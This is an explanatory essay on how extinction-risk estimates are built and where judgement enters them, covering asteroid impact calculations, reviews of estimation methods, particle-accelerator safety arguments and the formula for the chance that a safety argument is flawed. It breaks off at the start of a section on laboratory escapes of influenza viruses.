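# Calculation and judgement in estimates of human extinction risk from technology

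## What an extinction estimate is and how one can be made

An extinction estimate is a probability that humans will die out within a stated period, usually the next hundred years. Philosophers, physicists, economists and forecasters have published dozens of estimates for dangers including nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroid impact and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers use the figures to rank dangers, and politicians quote them in speeches.

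The figures differ by very large factors. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid causes an "existential catastrophe" in the next hundred years at 1 in a million. In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022), Salotti put the chance that an asteroid or comet kills everyone over the same span at 2.2 in a trillion, about 450,000 times smaller. The estimates differ this much even though asteroids are the danger with the best evidence. Waiting would not show which figure was better, because a century without a disaster would fit both almost equally well, and an extinction would leave nobody to compare them.

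### Outcomes and probabilities

Some of the gap comes from the choice of outcome. *Extinction* means the end of the human species. A *global catastrophe* is a disaster short of that, and authors set different thresholds for it. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament set theirs at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's *existential catastrophe* is broader than extinction. He defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA's 2020 forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*), which includes a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia as well as the death of everyone. An AI system that took lasting control of a living population could count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. Readers often miss the difference. Ord's estimate of the total risk from all dangers, 1 in 6, has circulated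 as a chance of extinction, for instance in the title of a 2023 article in The Conversation, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*.

The word "probability" also has two senses. A frequency is the share of past events that had a given outcome, such as the roughly one in six die rolls that show a three. A subjective probability is how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Repeated forecasts make such beliefs testable. A forecaster has good *calibration* if, for example, it rains on one in six of the days given a "1 in 6" chance of rain. There is no series of human extinctions to compare forecasts with, so nobody can test a forecaster's extinction estimates this way.

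People who hold subjective probabilities are supposed to revise them by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds a person starts with (the *prior*) by a measure of how strongly new evidence favours one possibility over the other. Suppose one person starts at 1 in 10 that a technology will cause human extinction, and another at 1 in a million. Both then learn something that is ten times more likely if the technology will cause extinction than if it won't. The first moves to about 53%, the second to about 1 in 100,000. Although they interpreted the same evidence in the same way, their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 50,000. In most sciences, enough evidence accumulates that the starting points stop mattering. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of risk estimates of this kind, point out that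 evidence about extinction is too sparse for that, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

### How far counting goes: asteroid impact

Small objects strike the Earth all the time, and cameras record them. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,202 meteoroids that a network of fireball cameras recorded between 2014 and 2024, and corrects for the ones that such cameras tend to miss. Above about 2 kg, objects become roughly eleven times rarer with each tenfold increase in mass. Telescopes have found an estimated 90–95% of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across. Objects between these sizes are poorly covered, and published estimates of how often a 10-metre object strikes the Earth range from once every two or three years to once every twenty to forty years.

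Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, worked out how often something wider than 140 metres hits the Earth, a size that can devastate a region. They generated five million imaginary objects from a model of the real population and used an orbit calculator at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth. The chance per object per year is then

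3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹

Surveys had found 10,502 such objects by mid-2023. The team averaged three published estimates and took this to be 46% of the total, which gives about 22,800 objects. Multiplying that total by the average yearly chance of impact per object gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, or one in roughly 11,000 years.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three hits. Two hits would have given 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the ordinary counting error on three events is somewhat larger than one. The result is still well within the range that other people reached by other methods. The estimates that Nugent and colleagues list, from 1941 onwards, all lie between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of fifty, which is narrow for this subject.

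The share of objects already found is a *parameter*, an input that somebody has to measure or guess. The three estimates of it range from about 38% to a little over 55%, and using either extreme instead of the 46% average changes the answer by about a fifth at most. There may also be *model error*, which means that the calculation leaves something out or has the wrong form, whatever values go into it. The simulation assumes that undiscovered objects travel on orbits like those of discovered ones. Eighty years of fairly stable estimates support that assumption. Objects from other stars, of which astronomers knew only two when the team wrote, might not fit it, and no range of values around the 46% would account for them.

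Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, cites Ord's estimate, based on the historical record, of a 1 in 1.5 million chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres or more across hits the Earth in an average century. For the coming century the figure drops to 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have looked for such asteroids and found none on course for the Earth. Newberry adds that, if the best models of the asteroid population are right, surveys have already tracked every near-Earth asteroid more than a kilometre across. Nearly all the remaining risk from the largest asteroids comes from the possibility that those models are wrong.

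An extinction estimate must also address whether anyone would survive the collision, and there is little direct data on this. Nugent and colleagues note that researchers can hardly validate models of the global effects and rely instead on evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and the traces of old impacts. Newberry simply assumes that a 10-kilometre object has at least a 1% chance of killing everyone. Salotti thinks that an impact of that size would leave safe places on Earth and sets the lethal diameter at 100 kilometres. A body that large would release about 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules, which, according to one published model, is enough to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans.

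Astronomers know of no near-Earth asteroid that large, so Salotti looks to comets that take more than 200 years to go round the Sun. He estimates that 1.5 giants of this kind cross the Earth's orbit, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that each visit carries a 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of a hit. For one century that gives

1.5 × (100 / 165,000) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹²

He allows for one or two orders of magnitude of doubt, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

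The choice of a lethal size affects the final estimate more than any dispute over the astronomy. Multiplying the 1 in 150 million chance of a 10-kilometre impact by Newberry's 1% gives a 1 in 15 billion chance of extinction. If every 10-kilometre impact were fatal, the chance would be 1 in 150 million. If extinction required a 100-kilometre impactor, as Salotti assumes, it would be about 1 in 450 billion. Figures also change when other sources report them. The Conversation's article gives Salotti's odds for the next century as 1 in 300 million. That matches the low end of his long-run rate of giant impacts, 0.03 in a billion years, and is more than a thousand times his figure for extinction.

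### Judgement in place of a count

Ord's table in *The Precipice* lists asteroids alongside dangers that have no comparable record. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (broadly, AI with goals at odds with human ones), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, and 1 in a million from asteroids. These numbers are his considered judgement, based on years of work and the evidence he sets out in the book, and he did not derive them with a formula. He asks readers not to take them as objective or precise, and writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

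MichaelA finds even that margin surprisingly confident and suspects that estimates may remain uncertain by whole orders of magnitude however much research is done. A commenter under the post suggests that the 3 may come from rounding. Rounding a guess to the nearest power of ten changes it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2, so Ord may mean only that he trusts himself to have picked the right power. It is also not quite clear what the 1 in 10 covers. MichaelA could not tell whether it includes only systems that seize power, or also people who misuse AI and a slow surrender of control to machines. MichaelA also suspects that Ord's 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage other than climate change is too high but admits to having no real argument for this, and it is hard to see what could settle the question.

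The Conversation's article suggests reading such numbers as a ranking, in which Ord thinks AI is more dangerous than climate change, and climate change more dangerous than asteroids. This is a fair way to use the table, but the total depends on the actual values, not just their order. More than half of the 1 in 6 comes from the AI row, for which nobody has a frequency. If the dangers are independent, changing Ord's estimate for AI to 1 in 100 would lower the total to 1 in 12. Multiplying his asteroid estimate by a hundred would hardly change the total.

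*Deep uncertainty* usually means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) attributes it to the subject itself, because extinction would require events that either have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent. Astronomers mostly share a model and argue about the values in it, whereas people estimating the risk from AI also disagree about which model to use.

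### Ten methods compared

Many methods lie between an orbital simulation and a single person's judgement. Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard in a paper republished as a book chapter in 2024. Some of the claims concern extinction, while others concern the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe. The review covers only how likely these events are, not how bad they would be.

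They judged each method on four criteria. *Rigour* is the ability to make good use of scarce evidence from several fields and to take in new information. *Uncertainty* covers whether the method lets users state how unsure they are, and whether it tends to hide or compound their doubts. *Accessibility* depends on how much time and skill a small research group would need. *Utility* means that the results are credible and help people choose policies. The table gives their ratings, with an asterisk beside those in which they had less confidence.

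| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends past frequencies, or multiplies a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Traces a failure back through "and" and "or" branches | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
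| Bayesian networks | Links many conditions through conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | Applies an existing climate, disease or asteroid model to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | States one person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
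| Weighted opinion | Counts some people's judgements more heavily, often by past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts, questions them closely or has them debate | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Reads a probability from the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

The asteroid simulation is an example of an adapted large model, and Ord's table is an example of individual opinion. No method rates well on every criterion. The methods rated most rigorous are hard to carry out, which partly explains why researchers so often choose the others. Beard and colleagues say that the ratings are themselves informal judgements.

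Analytical arguments get the lowest marks. The main one is the "doomsday argument", which needs no evidence about any particular danger. In one version, the present is assumed to be a random moment in the whole span of human history, past and future. The chance that it falls before the last 2.5% of that span is 97.5%, and if it does, the cmoing time is at least one thirty-ninth of the time already past. If humanity is 200,000 years old, it therefore has a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues would keep such arguments only as a source of priors.

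Extrapolation from history looks more objective but works little better. If an event has a true rate of 0.004 a year, a hundred years of records will contain no instance of it about two times in three, and an analyst who relies on such records will set the rate too low. The record also cannot include a catastrophe that wiped out humanity's ancestors, because nobody would be here to count it. Using the same method does not guarantee similar answers either. Two teams applied the same simple formula to the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

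Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues accept the use of opinion, which other sciences use successfully, but they criticise how carelessly people collect it. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few people who publish extinction estimates report having had any. Some leave out their doubts and their reasoning for fear of looking less credible.

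Better questioning can help experts give usable estimates. In unpublished work that the review describes, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. They tended to reject the idea outright. He pointed out that other natural events could do damage on that scale, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. They then gave usable answers that agreed fairly well. Only one still called the event impossible, now giving the reason that public health measures would always stop it in time. The change in their answers is encouraging about the method, but it also casts a little doubt on surveys that skip these steps.

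The 45% describes the literature as it stood in 2020. Researchers have since published models of AI risk that break it into explicit steps, each with its own probability. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people selected for accurate short-range predictions) gave extinction estimates well below those of the specialists. Models with explicit steps still rely on opinion. The review included a fault tree for AI and counted that study among the sources that relied on opinion. A diagram of the steps shows where the judgements enter, so a critic can dispute them one at a time.

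In an earlier paper, *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) compared seven methods and recommended that researchers combine them. One of the seven, evidential reasoning, lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. For example, someone might hold that human adaptability supports a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving, and leave the other 60% unassigned. Tonn and Stiefel also wanted a panel of experts to study the results of every method before giving an overall figure. Beard and colleagues object that such a panel may blend together methods that are useful because they differ.

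A reader can ask three questions about any extinction estimate. The first is whether the number depends on evidence and arithmetic or on who was asked, how they were asked and what they already believed. The second is how the estimate accounts for uncertainty, both in the parameters and in the model itself. The third is which decision, if any, the number could support, given that some critics would keep such figures for AI out of policy altogether.

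## Particle accelerators and the chance that a safety calculation is wrong

Physicists have several times had to work out whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Calculation should be more reliable here than for most human-made dangers, because they had well-tested theories and, for some experiments, billions of years of natural data. In an early attempt in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

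Physicists on the Manhattan Project were concerned about fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together and release energy. Fusion needs enormous temperatures, which an atomic bomb produces. If nitrogen nuclei in the heated air fused and released enough energy to heat the surrounding air until it fused too, the reaction could spread around the world.

The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air would radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that every direct collision between them causes a reaction, and they chose the more dangerous assumption wherever the facts were unclear. The calculated losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. The report's abstract,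 reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that only bombs far bigger than any then planned could produce the most worrying temperatures, and that the hot air would then lose energy through radiation even faster.

The last page is more tentative. It mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) found the case against a chain reaction convincing, but saw no estimate of the risk in it and no result from which to derive one.

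### Three in a million

The story nevertheless became famous for a number from a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the wartime bomb project, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out higher than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She could be right about the risk Compton would accept even if she was wrong about the risk somebody had calculated.

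Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the figure in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck in public and had good reason to if she was wrong. Philip Ball is more doubtful. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, published in Nautilus, he points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place.

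In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley used the figure of three in a million in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warning of a catastrophe. Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nobody has produced a calculation that gives the figure Dudley used.

### Disaster scenarios at Brookhaven

The same kind of question came up in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory had built on Long Island to smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, the controversy began partly by accident. Some people feared that RHIC would make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in print that this was not credible, but mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might make a new form of matter called strangelets.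 He thought a strangelet disaster was implausible too, but newspapers took up the idea, and Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review.

The review covers three scenarios. First, a black hole might swallow the Earth. The second is *vacuum decay*. If empty space is not in its state of lowest energy, a violent enough collision could tip a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Third, a collision might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

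*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relies mainly on theory. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole. A dangerous strangelet would require four unlikely conditions: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small pieces of it last long enough to do harm, the stable form is negatively charged, and a collision hot enough to break nuclei apart can produce a cold, fragile lump. They compare the last condition to making an ice cube in a furnace. A model that deliberately favours strangelet production gives one strangelet of a suitable kind in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

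### The argument from cosmic rays

Physicists cannot calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so they also looked for evidence that did not depend on those calculations. Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel through space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. They have been colliding with one another, and with stars and moons, for billions of years. If a RHIC collision could start a disaster, similar natural collisions should have started one already. Physicists therefore compared the number of natural collisions, none of which had the feared effect, with the number planned for the accelerator.

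For vacuum decay the comparison is simple. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had happened close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached the Earth. The resulting limit on the chance of a disaster during RHIC's lifetime is

(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

RHIC uses gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Natural gold-gold collisions are therefore about ten billion times rarer than iron-iron collisions, which raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

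Strangelets are harder to rule out. Cosmic rays strike iron in the Moon's soil directly because the Moon has no atmosphere to shield it. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 2 × 10¹⁷ cosmic-ray nuclei as heavy as gold have struck iron there at RHIC energies, a million times as many collisions as RHIC would make, and the Moon is still ordinary rock. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that a strangelet made on the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light, because the cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, and would probably break up in its next few collisions. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might move slowly enough to survive.

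Dar and colleagues therefore looked for natural head-on collisions, which happen when two cosmic rays meet in space. Suppose that each such collision makes a slow strangelet with probability *p*. Slow strangelets would stay near where they formed and end up in new stars. With the known number of cosmic rays, the gas that forms a star like the Sun would collect about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them in ten billion years. Each would convert its star to strange matter, in an explosion at least as bright as a supernova. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars and about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed half as many again. So

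(2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars × 10¹⁶ × *p*) / 10¹⁰ years < 0.0025 a year

which means that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the limit on the chance that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

This argument also has a gap, which the Brookhaven review describes. If strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before a star could form around them, those made in space would disappear harmlessly, while one made at RHIC would still have time to reach a nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues call such assumptions physically unmotivated. They add that avoiding the limits does not make a disaster more likely, and that no limit can hold if critics may assume whatever they like about the physics.

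### How small a risk is small enough

Kent collected the limits that the two groups had published on the risk from strangelets over RHIC's planned ten years of operation. Jaffe and colleagues gave three limits, based on different assumptions about how strangelets form, and tightened all of them when they revised their review in 2000.

| Source | Assumption | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Case I | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
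| Jaffe and colleagues | Case II | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Case III | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dar and colleagues | Earth destroyed quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | no revision |
| Dar and colleagues | Earth destroyed over up to a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | no revision |

These are upper limits, not estimates. If a thousand people have eaten a new kind of mushroom and none has died, the chance that it kills someone who eats it is probably below a few in a thousand, and may well be zero. The limit of 10⁻⁵ is therefore consistent with the theoretical figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵, but the natural evidence alone gives no reassurance beyond the 10⁻⁵ limit.

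Both groups had at first said that this evidence was reassuring enough by itself. The 1999 version of the Brookhaven review said that limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They got this figure by dividing 1 by 2 × 10⁻⁹, but it is the time after which their limit would allow the Earth's destruction to become likely. Kent pointed out these mistakes. The Brookhaven group removed its reassuring remarks, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and based its case on theory.

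Kent then multiplied the limits by the six billion people alive at the time. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the limit of 10⁻⁵ up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 members of the public. Kent calculated that a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year would match existing policy on radiation hazards, even if one places no value on future generations. The limit from Dar and colleagues is two million times weaker than that.

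Kent said that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing, and he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. But he objected that the physicists and administrators involved had judged for themselves what risk was acceptable. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation after the revision. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version. Kent wanted people, including experts with no stake in an experiment, to agree on acceptable limits before it took place. His own figure of 10⁻¹⁵ also depends on a judgement, that radiation policy is the right comparison, which no measurement of cosmic rays could confirm.

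### What survivors can observe

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom found a different problem with reasoning from survival. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. Suppose vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be gone by now, but any observers in a surviving one would look back on billions of years without a disaster, just as humans do. The Earth's long survival would then be weak evidence of safety. Philosophers call this an *observer selection effect*. Beard and colleagues found that most estimates of extinction risk ignore it.

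The effect is weaker for black holes and strangelets, because people could survive to see the damage if, for example, one had consumed Mars. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the survival of the other planets and of very old stars to set upper limits on those risks. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because it travels at the speed of light and destroys people at the moment they could first see it.

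Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's age to set an upper limit on the risk of vacuum decay. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, when there had been little time for a disaster to happen. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of how quickly habitable planets form, they calculated that this would be very surprising if the average time between disasters were less than about a billion years. The upper limit for natural disasters is therefore about 10⁻⁹ a year. According to the Brookhaven review, natural collisions outnumber those in accelerators by at least a thousand to one, so the upper limit for accelerators is about 10⁻¹² a year.

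Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the argument contained "a fundamental error". If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting, say, four billion years is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date gives no information about the rate. The argument works only for disasters that can also sterilise a region before its planets form, which includes vacuum decay but not a strangelet growing inside a planet. The objection applies less to the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. In that version, they thank Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier one.

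### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Black holes became the main worry at the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the European laboratory CERN. The 1999 review had dismissed them because making them would take gravity vastly stronger than RHIC could produce. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for saying that accelerators could not make them. Some physicists came to expect the LHC to produce tiny ones. They assumed that these would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate.

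In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed the risk from black holes at the LHC. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three layers in their analysis. The analysis first shows that several different physical theories imply rapid evaporation. It then supposes that black holes last instead. Cosmic rays would also have made such black holes, and any with an electric charge would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth. The LHC would therefore pose a danger of its own only if its black holes lost their charge but didn't evaporate, which known physics makes unlikely.

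Finally, the analysis assumes that stable, neutral black holes do exist and calculates how fast they would grow. In some versions of the theory, one would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. In the versions where it would grow quickly, cosmic rays would have left black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Those black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) agreed, and added that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets.

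Neither publication gives a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It argues that the chance of a mistake in the calculation must be far larger than that.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord and colleagues turned the objection into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that people need also covers the case where the argument has a flaw:

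P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(disaster) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the calculated risk further would barely change the total. It would still be 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ if the calculated risk were 10⁻⁴⁰, as Mangano suggested, or exactly zero, as Bethe said of the atmosphere.

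This is mostly a problem for very small probabilities. If a report puts a risk at 10%, the same correction adds at most about 0.0001 of a percentage point, which is negligible. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report states, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by no more than 1 in a billion, while it can rise by far more.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues started with retracted papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the retraction rate was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest error, rather than misconduct, accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum, though they acknowledge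 that physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

Ord and colleagues also considered errors in individual steps of a calculation. Studies of hospitals implied that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists are probably more careful and have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues suggested an error rate of around 1 in 1,000 for a simple calculation. The argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly limit the argument was meant to establish.

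Wrong arithmetic is only one way to fail. Ord and colleagues separate the calculation from the model, which describes the particular case, and from the theory behind it. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet, so for him the theory itself was incomplete. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that an argument is sound is

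P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Checking the arithmetic again improves only the last factor.

### How much the correction depends on judgement

The formula is a rule of probability and is hard to dispute, but the numbers in it are much more open to question, especially the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The worked example uses 1 in 1,000 for that chance, a figure that was chosen rather than calculated. If it had been 1 in a billion, the correction would have left the total at about 1 in a billion.

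Ord and colleagues calculated how low two unknown probabilities would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable if society were willing to tolerate 1,000 expected deaths: the chance that the safety argument is flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is. With 6.5 billion people alive, the two must multiply to less than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low value without an argument for it, and concluded that the LHC safety report should not be the final safety assessment.

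The 0.15% figure may not be so low. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and many flaws would not change the conclusion. Dar and colleagues found a gap in the reasoning from the Moon, and Tegmark and Bostrom found one in the reasoning from survival. Ord and colleagues count the second gap as a flaw that went unnoticed for RHIC's first five years. Neither gap turned out to hide a disaster. Castle Bravo shows that a flaw can do harm, but the bomb's designers were already trying to produce an explosion.

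One way to estimate the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is to consider the four conditions in the Brookhaven review, all of which must hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. Someone who gives each condition an independent 1 in 10 chance would put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. Someone who gives each 1 in 100 would put it at 1 in 100 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the first person's overall estimate rises to about 1 in 10 million, while the second's stays at about 1 in a billion. The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred because the two people have different beliefs about strange matter, and the cosmic-ray argument was meant to avoid relying on such beliefs.

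Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everyday actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, they say, and *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster. That seems right, but it requires somebody to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to count. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that the risk is 1 in a million makes the overall risk about 1 in 10 million.

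People can do more to reduce the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations and that a separate team look for flaws in the argument. They also recommend using several independent arguments, and praise Giddings and Mangano for doing so. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. If the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 1,000, the second term falls from 1 in a million with one argument to 1 in a trillion with three.

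The three arguments about black holes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because the same two physicists wrote them all and each draws on theories of gravity. The evidence from stars is very different from the theory of evaporation, which should make a shared mistake less likely. But if there is even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance that they fail together is about 1 in 100,000, and a fourth argument with the same weakness would not reduce it.

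## Laboratory escapes and two answers from one formula

The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN had no past disasters to count, but some laboratories that study dangerous microbes keep records of their accidents. An estimate of how often an accident could start a pandemic can therefore begin with how often accidents have happened. In 2014 and 2015, two sides in a dispute over influenza research used the same formula and the same accident reports, but their results differed by a factor of about 40 million.

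The dispute was about experiments on whether bird flu viruses can spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. Two months later Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They gave an example of the risk calculation they wanted and invited others to challenge its numbers. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did such ferret experiments, replied the next month in the same journal, *mBio*.

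### The inputs

Both sides multiplied two probabilities:

P(pandemic) = P(laboratory infection) × P(wide spread | laboratory infection)

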